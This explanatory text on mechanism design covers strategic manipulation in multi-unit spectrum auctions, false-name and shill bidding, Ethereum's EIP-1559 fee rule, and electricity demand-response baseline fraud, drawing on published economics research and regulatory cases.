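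In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel and Cramton (1998) stated the general problem that large bidders reduce their demand to pay less for what they win, and so sometimes lose units to smaller bidders who value them less. In the published version, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) proved that when each bidder values every unit equally up to some capacity, no equilibrium of the uniform-price auction is efficient unless all the capacities are the same and the supply is an exact multiple of that capacity. When both conditions hold, as in the example with two bidders who each want two units, truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome with a price of zero.

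When a uniform-price auction sells a single item at the highest losing bid, it is a second-price auction, and bidders do best by bidding their true values. The US Treasury adopted uniform pricing for all its marketable debt in 1998, and Ausubel and colleagues attribute the switch partly to officials wrongly extending a result about single-item auctions to auctions of many units. They don't conclude that winners should pay their own bids instead. That rule raised more revenue in one of their examples (61 against 56) and less in another (62 against 73), even when they compared it with the truthful equilibrium of the uniform-price auction.

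Ausubel and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which Kagel and Levin found that people substantially reduced their demand under uniform pricing, in both sealed and open auctions. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Lucking-Reiley found that in sports card auctions with more than two bidders, the effect shrank as competition grew but did not vanish.

### Why open bidding makes it easier

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has sold spectrum since 1994 through simultaneous ascending auctions. Bidding takes place in rounds, all licences stay open together, and the sale ends when a round passes without a new bid on any licence. Each licence has its own price, but bidders move to the cheaper of two similar licences, which keeps their prices close. In a July 1994 sale, similar licences sold on average within 0.3% of the mean price for their category. The incentives are therefore much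 like those of a uniform-price auction.

An open auction gives bidders a further reason to ask for less, because each can watch the other cut back and respond at once. Suppose the price rises steadily from zero, and the two bidders who each want two units can only lower the number they ask for. One of them values each unit at 60 and sees the other drop to one unit straight away. If it also drops to one, the sale ends and it gains 60. If it holds out for both, it wins them only if its rival's value is below 60, and its expected gain is 36. It therefore drops to one, and because each bidder can foresee this, both ask for one unit from the start. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, use this example to show that, under certain assumptions about what bidders infer from each other, the truthful equilibrium of the sealed auction disappears in the open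 one.

Bidders can see what an even split of two identical units would be, but when hundreds of different licences are for sale, they also have to settle who gets which. An open auction lets them do that through their bids.

### An offer in the opening bid

In October 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile spectrum. Any new bid on a block had to exceed the standing bid by at least 10%. Mannesmann, one of the two largest operators, opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. In the second round its main rival, T-Mobil, bid just over 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid in the third round, so the auction ended with each company winning five blocks.

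Klemperer (2002) quotes a T-Mobil manager who denied any agreement but said the company had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer."

Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), who had advised one of the bidders, argue in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* that the result can be explained without open or tacit collusion. In their model, two firms have the same values, and each extra block is worth less than the one before. If one firm tries to take a sixth block, the other wins it back, and the only lasting effect is a higher price. Splitting the blocks evenly at a low price is therefore an equilibrium, and in a slightly simplified version of the model it is the only one that survives the usual test for credible threats. The auction rules made it safer to settle early because they stopped a firm that had cut back to five blocks from bidding for more later.

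The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The model explains why each firm would settle for half the spectrum, but not which half each would take. Mannesmann's prices signalled that. Grimm and colleagues themselves say the opening bid was meant partly to coordinate with T-Mobil and partly to drive out two smaller operators, each of which already held about twice as much spectrum in that band as the whole sale offered. The taxpayer lost revenue, but the even split was still efficient if the two large firms valued the spectrum equally.

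Bidders don't always settle early when they can. In Germany's sale of third-generation spectrum the following year, Mannesmann and Deutsche Telekom kept bidding to try to push out an entrant, and paid significantly more than necessary, according to *A Stylized Model of the German UMTS Auction*. In Germany's 2015 auction, three operators could have stopped at round 32 with bids totalling €1,954 million, according to *The German spectrum auction*, a trade-press analysis. They continued to round 181 and paid €5,081 million (Mann, 2015, *German spectrum auction raises over €5bn*). The analysis finds that the extra rounds moved one block from Telefónica to Vodafone.

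### Market numbers in the last three digits

From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC sold 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. After each round, it published every bid with the bidder's name. Bidders could offer any whole number of dollars above the minimum, so they could use the last three digits of a large bid to signal a market's number at almost no cost. Cramton and Schwartz call this code bidding.

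The main example is a contest between USWest and McLeod for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod had held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000 since round 24. In round 59 USWest, which had shown no recent interest in Waterloo, bid $313,378 there, an amount ending in Rochester's market number. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid. McLeod then bid on Rochester once more, and USWest responded by bidding $62,378, again ending in 378, on another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won it for $1,059,000.

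To find such cases, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program that searched all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation. It picked out bids by a firm that had shown no interest in a market for ten rounds and had just been outbid on another licence by the rival it was now outbidding. The firm also had to have bid on the contested licence within two rounds. The program returned 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. Cramton and Schwartz examined these by hand and discarded any with an unclear motive, which left 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with market numbers in the bids and 14 without. In 19 of them, the signalling firm soon won the licence it wanted.

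The direct cost to the government looks small. Cramton and Schwartz used features such as population density and the number of early bidders to predict what the licences won through signalling would otherwise have sold for. They estimated a loss of $12 million to $18 million, in a sale that raised more than $2 billion. Retaliatory bids also raised prices in the markets where firms placed them.

That estimate leaves out any contest that never began because a rival feared retaliation, so the economists also compared the prices that different bidders paid. Six of the 153 firms signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three licences in each market, they paid an average of $2.52 per resident, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. After adjustment for the features of each market and for Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41.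 The signalling firms thus paid about 31% less than the others. Cramton and Schwartz give 36% because they divide the gap by the average of the two prices. On the third licence, which the FCC reserved for smaller firms, the adjusted saving was about 16%.

This comparison can't show that signalling caused the discount. AT&T won nearly half of the six firms' licences but started only four of the 37 bouts, though the other five firms paid even less than AT&T. Firms that signal may also be better at finding bargains. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the US Department of Justice on the matter, call the evidence circumstantial and their reading of the bids a hypothesis.

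### What the remedies give up

The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short menu of preset increments instead of typing in an amount. This left no free digits for a message, but it also meant bidders could no longer bid exactly what a licence was worth to them. The change would not have prevented the 14 bouts without market numbers, and a bidder in Mannesmann's position could still have bid one step lower on half the blocks than on the rest.

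A regulator can also hide the bidders' names. USWest could punish McLeod only because it knew which licences McLeod held. Anonymity works best alongside preset increments, since a firm can otherwise identify itself through the last digits of its bids. NorthCoast, one of the six signalling firms, ended many of its bids in 011. However, anonymity also hides information that bidders could use honestly. A bid from an experienced operator is better evidence of a licence's value than one from a speculator, and an operator may want to know who will run the neighbouring network.

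Sealed bids limit signalling further, because bidders cannot respond to bids they don't see until the end. But bidders must then commit without learning how much others think the spectrum is worth, or whether they can win two neighbouring licences that are worth much more together. Sealed bids also don't stop demand reduction, since A gained by asking for one unit instead of two in a sealed auction.

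In a clock auction, the auctioneer announces a rising price and bidders state only how many units they want. Bidders therefore can't encode messages in the digits of their bids or make the price jump unexpectedly. The seller has to treat the units in a category as interchangeable, so a bidder can't express a preference for a particular block. Bidders can still reduce demand, as they did in the clock auction that ended immediately at a price of zero.

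The economist Lawrence Ausubel designed a version of the clock auction that removes the gain from demand reduction. As the price rises, a bidder "clinches" a unit as soon as its rivals' combined demand leaves that unit free, and it pays the price at that moment. In the example, B wants one of the two units, so A clinches the other at a price of zero. B drops out at 8, and A clinches the second unit at that price. A pays 8 in total and gains 12, compared with 10 if it had asked for only one unit. A has no reason to hold back, because its own bids never affect the price of a unit it wins.

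These are the payments the VCG rule would charge, so the clinching auction has the same low revenue and vulnerability to false identities. Identical units can also sell at very different prices. If B valued its unit at 12 instead of 8, A would still clinch one unit for nothing, while B would have to wait until A dropped out and then pay 10. A regulator would then have to explain why the small firm paid more than the large one for an identical unit.

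### Programs that learn to bid low

The German and American bidders were people who understood what a rival's bid meant. Bidding programs can also end up with low prices, even when they keep no record of rivals' bids. This matters in online advertising, where software enters thousands of auctions a day.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning programs that competed for one item in each round. The item was worth 1 to both, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program kept one estimate for each of the 19 possible bids and experimented less often over time. After each auction, it learned only whether it had won and what it had earned. The study included 1,000 experiments for each auction format, each with a million auctions.

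In a single first-price or second-price auction, the only Nash equilibrium is for both programs to bid 0.95. The programs reached it in second-price auctions, where revenue averaged 0.95. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, revenue averaged 0.24.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations. One was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because honest bidding is always best. But when they charged winners a blend of the two bids, which removes that property, the programs still bid competitively if the blend was close to the second-price rule. Another was that first-price bidders rarely find a profitable higher bid. Limiting experiments to neighbouring bids made such bids easier to find but changed little. The researchers also started the programs at low bids. With enough experimentation, second-price bidders raised their bids back to the top, but first-price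 bidders did not.

The best-supported explanation is that the winner of a first-price auction gains by winning as cheaply as possible. Suppose both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time, and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, so it tries various bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, which is less than its recorded earnings at 0.30, so both drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner saves nothing by lowering its bid, so bids don't tend to fall in this way.

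More competition weakened the effect but did not remove it. With three programs, low bids were harder to sustain unless the programs put even more weight on future rewards. When each auction included a random outside bid, two programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although they would have done best together by bidding 0.50.

Changing what the programs learned after each auction had a much larger effect. Banchio and Skrzypacz told each program the lowest bid that would have won, so that it could calculate what all 19 bids would have earned and update every estimate. Once the rival has moved to 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would earn nothing, so the program's estimate for 0.30 falls sharply instead of staying high because of earlier profits. With this information, bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving it to bidders in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price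 format.

Disclosure helped the seller here because these programs used the information only to judge their own past bids, whereas bidders in the FCC's sale used it to signal and retaliate. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs able to remember recent bids might use it to take turns winning, in which case disclosure could hurt the seller.

Later work suggests that the low bids depend heavily on the kind of program and the choices open to it. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the fall in revenue to specific implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024, revised 2025) tested several learning methods in a model of public procurement, where the lowest bid wins a contract. Each firm could bid either a fair price or a higher, collusive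 one. Two equal firms that bid the same price each earn half of it on average, while a firm that bids fairly against a high bidder takes the whole contract. The lowest-bid rule was generally resistant to tacit coordination, though not immune to it.

The procurement result contradicts the one for advertising auctions less directly than it may seem, because a firm with only two prices to choose from can't undercut its rival by one small step. The Q-learning bidders returned together to low bids through such small steps. Real auctions usually allow fine steps, as the first-price simulations did. But real bidders differ in what an item is worth to them and in the software they use, and Banchio and Skrzypacz tested neither difference.

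## False identities and fake bids in Vickrey and blockchain fee auctions

The VCG rule, which charges each winner the value the other bidders lose because it takes part, makes truthful bidding the best choice only if every bid comes from a different bidder. Online, an agent can open a second account in minutes, and a seller can bid in its own auction through an account that seems unrelated to it. A false-name bid is one that an agent enters under an additional identity it controls.

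### Two items for nothing

Suppose two items are for sale. Bidder 1 offers 10 for the pair, and bidder 2 values the pair at 9. Neither has any use for a single item. If both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins and pays 9.

Bidder 2 can instead register as two people, each of whom offers 10 for one item. These bids total 20, which beats bidder 1's offer. The first identity owes the difference between the value everyone else would get without it and the value they get with it. The others would get 10 without it, whether bidder 1 takes the pair or the second identity takes its item, and they still get 10 with it, so it owes nothing. The same calculation applies to the second identity. Bidder 2 therefore gets both items for free, and the seller's revenue falls from 9 to zero.

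Total value falls only from 10 to 9 because the two bidders' values are close. Bidder 2 could use the same trick even if the pair were worth only 1 to it, and the auction would waste 90% of the possible value.

An agent can also gain from false names without overstating its values. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which an agent values each of two items at 7 and a rival offers 12 for the pair. If the agent bids under one name, it wins both items and pays 12. If it uses two names and bids 7 for one item under each, it still wins both but pays 5 for each, or 10 in total. The items go to the bidder who values them most in either case, and only the seller is worse off, receiving 2 less.

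Separate bidders can do the same thing together, even if all of them would otherwise lose. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a sale of two spectrum licences in which one bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and two small firms will each pay $0.5 billion for one licence. The small firms get nothing if everyone bids truthfully, but if both small firms bid $2 billion, each wins a licence for free.

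However, the small firms have to trust each other. If one bids $2 billion and the other bids only $0.5 billion, the first pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion, while the second still pays nothing. An agent with two accounts doesn't need to trust a partner, which makes false-name bidding easier than collusion.

All of these examples include a bidder that wants the items only as a pair. Suppose the large bidder would instead pay $1 billion for either licence and $2 billion for both. The small firms would then owe $1 billion each for licences worth half that, so the scheme would fail. Yokoo and colleagues proved that VCG is safe from false-name bids when the goods are gross substitutes for every bidder. Identical units meet this condition if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. But sellers often invite bids on packages because some items are worth more together,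 as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*.

### What a safe rule has to give up

An auction rule is false-name-proof if an agent always does best by bidding truthfully under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such rule for selling several different items can always be efficient. Their proof compares three cases, in each of which a rival offers a fixed amount, say 12, for a pair of items.

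In the first case, two separate bidders each want one item and value it at 10. An efficient rule gives them the items, since their combined value of 20 is more than 12. Each would still have won by reporting any value above 2, so a truthful rule can't charge either of them more than 2.

Now suppose a single agent wants both items and values each at 10. It could recreate the first case by bidding under two names, and would then pay at most 4. A false-name-proof rule therefore can't charge it more than 4 when it bids under one name.

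Finally, suppose the agent values each item at only 5. The rival should win, because its 12 is more than the agent's total of 10. But if the agent claims to value each item at 10, it wins both for at most 4. It gains by lying, so the rule isn't false-name-proof after all.

Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) showed in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that a false-name-proof rule for auctioning m different goods can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the maximum total value, which is 67% for two goods and 18% for ten. The bound applies to rules that involve no randomness and treat all goods alike, when there are at least m + 1 bidders. It holds even if each bidder wants only one particular package. It also assumes "independence of irrelevant good", which means that if a bidder is winning everything and the seller adds a good that only this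 bidder wants, the bidder still wins everything, provided its value is high enough.

With two goods, the worst case has three bidders. The first offers 10 for the pair, the second offers just under 10 for good A, and the third offers just under 5 for good B. The best allocation gives A to the second bidder and B to the third, for a total value of almost 15. But if the rule let the third bidder win, a higher bidder in its place would also pay less than 5 for B, and by symmetry the second bidder would then pay less than 5 for A. The second bidder, who loses when it faces only the first, could therefore add a high bid on B under another name and get both goods for less than A alone is worth to it. If adding the third bid instead made the second bidder the only winner, the second bidder could submit that bid itself under another name. To prevent both tricks, the rule has to give the pair to the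 first bidder, for a total value of 10. Each further good can add another bidder who offers just under 5 for it and gets nothing.

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells all m goods as one bundle in a second-price auction, but it guarantees only 1/m of the maximum total value. Iwasaki and colleagues designed a rule that guarantees 2/(m + 1) when each bidder wants one particular package. Their rule sets a minimum price for the whole bundle equal to twice the second-highest bid on a single good.

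In one example, a bidder offers 5 for a pair of goods, and two others offer 4 and 3 for one good each. The minimum price for the pair is 6, so the bidder offering 5 loses and the other two win, paying 2.5 each. Under VCG they would have paid 2 and 1. An agent that controlled both winning identities would pay 5 whether or not it split its bid, so it has no reason to split it. If the lowest bid is 2 instead of 3, however, the minimum price drops to 4 and the pair goes to the bidder who offered 5, although the other two value the goods at 6 in total. The rule also never allows more than two winners, however many goods are for sale.

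An agent can manipulate an auction in more ways if it can abandon an identity afterward. In an example by Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for items A and B together, another offers 40 for A, and a third values B at 20. The third bidder loses if it bids truthfully. If it instead uses two identities to bid 100 for A and 60 for B, both bids win, at prices of 40 and zero. It then takes B for free and abandons the identity that owes 40. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) proves that, under the same condition on irrelevant goods, a rule that also withstands this trick can't guarantee more than 1/m, so selling everything as a bundle has the best possible guarantee. According to the paper, these are worst cases, and such rules may do well most of the time.

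### When a second name costs more than it saves

In the opening example, bidder 2 knew which bid it had to beat. If it had instead faced two rivals who each offered 8 for a single item, its two identities would have paid 16 for a pair worth 9.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) asks whether truthful bidding is still a good choice when bidders know only the probabilities of what others want. In its model, two identical items are for sale, and each bidder wants either one or both. Suppose a bidder values the pair at 1.0. If its rival offers 0.8 for the pair, a truthful bid costs 0.8, while bidding 0.5 under each of two identities costs 0.6 in total, saving 0.2. If the rival offers 0.4 for a single item, a truthful bid for the pair costs 0.4, while the two identities pay 0.4 each, so splitting costs an extra 0.4. In this example, splitting saves money on average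 only if the rival wants both items with a probability of more than two thirds.

Gafni and colleagues proved that truthful bidding is an equilibrium in a VCG auction with two bidders if the probability that a bidder wants just one item is at least two thirds, whatever the distribution of values. VCG is then fully efficient, and no rule designed to withstand false names can do better.

This protection weakens with more bidders. When there are three or more, no single threshold works for every distribution of values, and in the cases computed, the required probability of single-item demand rose with the number of bidders.

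Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, reached a stronger conclusion for very cautious bidders who have no probabilities to work with. Such a bidder compares two possible bids only in the situations where they lead to different results, and prefers the one whose worst result is better. If all bidders choose this way and bids come in discrete steps, VCG produces the best allocation even when false names are possible, however bidders value the items. The result depends on this caution, and a program that maximises its average profit would accept an occasional loss if the attack usually succeeded.

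A seller's choice depends on what it knows about demand. If most bidders want single items, VCG with some risk of false names is probably better than a rule with an 18% guarantee. But if one bidder is known to want only the whole package, bidding under false names is cheap and safe for the attacker.

### Making identities scarce

A platform can avoid the problem by verifying that each account belongs to a different person. Conitzer and Yokoo doubted that most online services would do this, because users dislike handing over official identification and platforms want as many users as possible. They also reviewed lighter checks. A CAPTCHA, a test that is easy for people and hard for programs, blocks mass registration by software but not a person who registers twice by hand. A limit on accounts per internet address must be high because many people may share one address. These checks can stop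 a spammer from opening thousands of accounts, but a bidder may need only two to manipulate an auction.

In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposed checking only some groups of bids, chosen based on the bids themselves. If some bids in a group come from the same agent, the auctioneer discards some of them. In the opening example, comparing the two winners' identities would be enough to expose bidder 2. This saves effort and spares most participants, but the platform still needs a reliable way to tell whether two accounts have the same owner.

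Another response is to charge for each identity. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) shows that a small charge may not be enough. In its example, participants share a reward of 10 equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1. An agent that faces three others earns 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the same formula, it would earn the most with 14 identities.

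Deterring a second identity would take a charge of at least 1.5, more than half of the 2.5 that an honest participant receives. In the two-item auction, the charges on bidder 2's two identities would have to total at least 9, which is all the items are worth to it. A charge works best when honest participants keep an identity for a long time and can spread the charge over many transactions.

Some rules give an agent no reason to split its bid among false identities. Under the Kelly mechanism, discussed in connection with bandwidth, an agent that divides a bid of 3 into bids of 2 and 1 gets the same total share for the same money. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna warn that such pro-rata rules can lose this property if an agent can commit its identities in advance to act as independent participants, for example through a program on a blockchain. Rivals may then bid less because they appear to face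 more competitors.

### When the auctioneer makes up a bid

An auctioneer can also use false names. Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are 10 and 7. The winner should pay 7, but an auctioneer who has seen the bids can add a fake one of 9.99 and charge the winner that instead. The winner can't detect the fake bid, because a real rival could have bid 9.99.

Sellers do bid on their own goods, a practice called shill bidding. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that nearly 10% of all bidders on eBay Motors were shills. This evidence is about people, and the results on false-name bids above are theorems about agents that maximise their own gain or follow a stated rule of caution. Neither involves learning programs or language models.

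*Credible Auctions* (Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, 2020) defines an auction as credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break its rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. The paper models the sale of one item to bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, and only the winner pays.

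Their trilemma is that an auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can have at most two of three properties: being static (each bidder submits one sealed bid), strategy-proof and credible. The first-price auction is static and credible, because the winner pays exactly what it bid and would notice if the auctioneer changed the price. The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof, and the ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible. All three auctions need a suitable minimum price to maximise revenue.

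Setting the revenue-maximising minimum price removes the auctioneer's incentive to fake bids in an ascending auction. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, which makes that minimum price 50. If one bidder drops out at 60, the auctioneer can sell to the other at 60 or pretend that the first is still bidding and continue to 70. The remaining bidder's value is above 70 with a probability of 75%, so faking the bid earns 52.5 on average, less than the 60 from selling immediately.

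Without a minimum price, the first bidder might drop out at 30. The auctioneer would then earn 35.7 on average, instead of 30, by faking bids to continue the auction to 50.

The choice between these formats depends on which drawback the seller can accept. First-price bidders have to guess how far to shade their bids, while an ascending auction needs everyone to follow the bidding over time. A static, strategy-proof sale needs either an auctioneer whom bidders trust or a technical way to prove that every bid is genuine.

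### An auction run by a stranger every twelve seconds

Ethereum is a public ledger with its own currency, maintained by thousands of computers. Every twelve seconds, the network randomly picks one participant, the block producer, to add a block of users' transactions to the ledger. Space in the block is limited, so users bid for it by offering fees. The producer acts as the auctioneer, seeing the bids and choosing the winners, but users have no reason to trust it. It can also submit its own transactions under as many addresses as it likes, because new addresses are free.

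Until August 2021, Ethereum used a first-price auction, so users had to guess what others would bid. A second-price auction would have let users safely bid what their transactions were worth to them, but it would have given block producers a reason to add fake bids. For example, if a block has room for two transactions and the bids are 10, 8 and 3, each winner pays the highest losing bid, 3, and the producer collects 6. If the producer adds a fake bid of 7.99, that becomes the highest losing bid, and the producer collects 15.98.

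Ethereum instead adopted a rule known as EIP-1559, which sets a base fee by formula. The network measures the size of transactions in units called gas and sets a target for gas per block, equal to half of the maximum. After each block,

next base fee = base fee × [1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target)/target].

The base fee stays the same if a block uses exactly the target amount of gas. A full block uses twice the target, so the fraction equals 1 and the fee rises by 12.5%. An empty block uses no gas, so the fraction equals −1 and the fee falls by 12.5%. This rule is a version of Walras's procedure that uses gas consumption in place of reported demand.

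Each user states the most it will pay and may add a tip for the producer. The network burns (destroys) the base fee, and the producer keeps only the tip.

Tim Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) analysed this rule for a producer that cares only about the current block. Such a producer has no reason to add fake transactions, because earlier blocks have already fixed the base fee and the producer would have to pay it on the fake transactions too. As long as the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, users do best by stating their true value as their maximum and adding a small tip to cover the producer's costs. When demand suddenly outgrows the block, users have to outbid one another with tips, so they must again guess what others will bid, as in a first-price auction.

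Burning the base fee prevents private deals between users and block producers to avoid it. Suppose the base fee is 100 and a user would pay at most 60 to have a transaction included. If the producer kept the fee, it could include the transaction and secretly refund 45. The user would pay 55 and both would gain, so the official fee would not determine what the user actually pays. When the network destroys the 100, the two would lose 40 between them, so they have no reason to make the deal.

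In *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023), Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved that the remaining weakness under congestion is unavoidable. They required that users always do best by bidding truthfully and that a producer and a single user can never gain by colluding. If block space is limited, the only rule that meets both requirements, even among rules that use randomness, is one that never includes any transaction. Even with unlimited space, a rule that meets both must give the producer zero fee revenue.

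A small example gives some intuition for the result. Suppose a block has one place left, the burned fee is 100, and two users value the place at 110 and 150. If the rule chooses between them at random, the user left out can bribe the producer to swap them. If it chooses by tip, both users will bid less than the place is worth to them. If it gives the place to the higher bidder and burns the second-highest bid, the producer can ignore the bid of 110 so that the winner pays only 100, and the two can share the saving of 10.

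### Empty blocks that lower the fee

Producers have a reason to want a low base fee, because the base fee is burned and users who pay less of it can tip producers more. The producer in Roughgarden's model doesn't try to lower the fee because it ignores future blocks. A producer that expects to add more blocks soon might leave a block empty to lower the fee. Five empty blocks in a row would cut the fee almost in half within a minute.

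Suppose each block normally carries 100 transactions, the base fee is 100 and every user tips 1, so a producer earns 100 in tips per block. If the producer leaves its block empty, it gives up that 100 and the base fee falls to 87.5. The next block can fit the 100 delayed transactions and 100 new ones. Even more users may want to be included at the lower fee, and those who were paying the old fee could tip up to 12.5 more.

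Let t be the tip per transaction in the next block. Whoever produces that block earns 200t instead of the usual 100. A producer that makes a quarter of all blocks gains on average if 0.25 × (200t − 100) is more than 100, which means tips must rise above 2.5. A producer that knows it will also make the next block gains if tips rise above 1. Ethereum's block producers are known a few minutes in advance, so a large one can wait until it is due to make two blocks in a row.

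The proposal for EIP-1559 noted that a participant with more than half of block production might deliberately lower the base fee. In *Base Fee Manipulation in Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023), Azouvi, Goren and colleagues showed that the attack can be profitable for a participant with less than half, if users and block producers behave rationally. Small producers sometimes gain by joining in without an agreement, because a lower base fee benefits whoever produces the next blocks.

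These conclusions come from a model, and the profit depends on how much tips rise. If users wait for a later block instead of raising their tips, the attacker gives up income and gains nothing. A producer of an empty block also loses any trading profit it could have made by choosing and ordering the transactions.

Burning the fee stops producers from faking demand but gives them a reason to hide it. It also means the network must pay for its security in other ways, mainly by issuing new currency to producers. Letting producers keep the fee would remove the motive for empty blocks but allow the secret refunds again. A designer could instead base the fee on average use over many blocks, so that one empty block lowers it less. The fee would then respond more slowly to real surges in demand, and users would spend more time bidding against one another with tips.

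## Electricity markets: inflated baselines and congestion created for pay

Ethereum's base fee follows measured use, so a block producer can lower it by leaving a block empty. Many payments in electricity markets also depend on a quantity that the recipient can change. A factory that promises to cut its consumption is paid for the difference between its usual use and its use on the day, so it can earn more by raising its usual use. A power station can earn money by relieving a line that its own sales helped to overload.

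### Paying customers to use less

When demand for electricity peaks, the last power stations to start up are expensive. Paying some customers to use less for a few hours, known as demand response, can be cheaper. A meter can't measure what a customer would have used without the payment, so the grid operator estimates that figure, the baseline, from past use and pays for the difference between the baseline and the metered amount.

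Suppose a customer normally uses 100 kWh an hour, at 0.10 per kWh, and the operator sets the customer's baseline by averaging its use over ten hours. If the customer uses 120 kWh in each of those hours, the extra electricity costs it 10 × 20 × 0.10 = 20. When it returns to 100 kWh for a one-hour event, the operator records a reduction of 20 kWh and pays 2 per kWh, or 40 in total. The customer is 20 better off and has used 200 kWh more than it would have without the programme.

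More generally, inflating the baseline pays if

event hours × payment per kWh > baseline hours × price per kWh.

The size of the inflation cancels out of this condition, so if a customer gains from wasting a little electricity, it gains more by wasting more. The customer's gain also grows each time the operator reuses the same baseline, because the customer pays to inflate that baseline only once.

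### Five days of measurement, six months of pay

In 2005 New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, started a programme in which large customers could offer each day to cut their use the next day between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. ISO-NE set a new customer's baseline from the customer's first five business days and then updated it daily. It left out days for which it had accepted the customer's offer, because reduced use on those days would have lowered the baseline. But this meant a customer whose offers ISO-NE accepted every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely. ISO-NE accepted nearly every offer at $50 per MWh, the lowest permitted, because market prices in those hours were almost always higher.

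The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, pursued two paper mills in Maine over this programme. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out the facts that the first, Rumford, accepted. The mill used about 95 MW and normally generated almost all of it on site. Managers had the generator turned down during programme hours on the five baseline days in July 2007. The mill's grid purchases jumped to 30–45 MW just before 7 a.m. and fell to 5–10 MW just after 6 p.m.

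Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on the extra power and to recover it within a week. It then ran the mill as usual, and for six months ISO-NE paid for reductions that never took place. The payments came to $3.34 million, of which Rumford received $2.84 million, about 24 times what it had expected to spend. The rest went to the consultant that devised the plan (Competitive Energy Services) and the company that enrolled the mill.

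Rumford's senior managers had repeatedly asked the consultant whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant had assured them it was. The mill settled without admitting or denying fraud. FERC set a $10 million penalty on top of repayment, but Rumford was in bankruptcy proceedings, so FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, only $200,000 more than the mill had received. FERC (2013) also issued a penalty order against the consultant, which had earlier told the Sun Journal that the case would not stand up to scrutiny.

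The second mill, Lincoln, did the same on a smaller scale and contested the case. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that the mill had turned down a generator by 3 MW during the baseline hours, at a cost of about $10,000, and received $379,016 over the following months. Lincoln had also checked with the company that enrolled it that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. It argued that no rule forbade what it did and that nobody had told it how a mill with its own generator should set a baseline. FERC answered that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule, and that the mill only had to operate as usual.

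Lincoln also argued that its generator was itself a form of demand response, because it already reduced the mill's purchases from the grid, and that the right baseline was therefore the mill's use without it. There is a real ambiguity here, since a baseline is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. But Lincoln would have run the generator whether or not anyone paid it to, and it turned the generator down only in the hours that counted toward the baseline.

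A federal court refused to dismiss FERC's case in April 2016. By then Lincoln had filed for bankruptcy and sold most of its assets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) treated the $5 million penalty and the repayment as claims on its remaining assets and ranked the penalty behind ordinary creditors' claims. Lincoln neither admitted nor denied fraud.

ISO-NE addressed the weakness much faster than the courts dealt with the mills. In February 2008 it changed the minimum offer, which rose to $121 per MWh within days. With a higher minimum, ISO-NE would accept offers less often, so baselines would update more often. Rumford stopped offering, and ISO-NE accepted no more of Lincoln's offers after 7 February. The higher minimum also shut out any customer that would have made a real cut in its use for $60 per MWh.

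### Stadium lights before an emergency

To keep a baseline current, an operator can measure electricity use in the hours just before an event. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, allowed this as one of several methods. However, it gave customers one or two hours' notice of an event, so they could change their use while it was still being measured.

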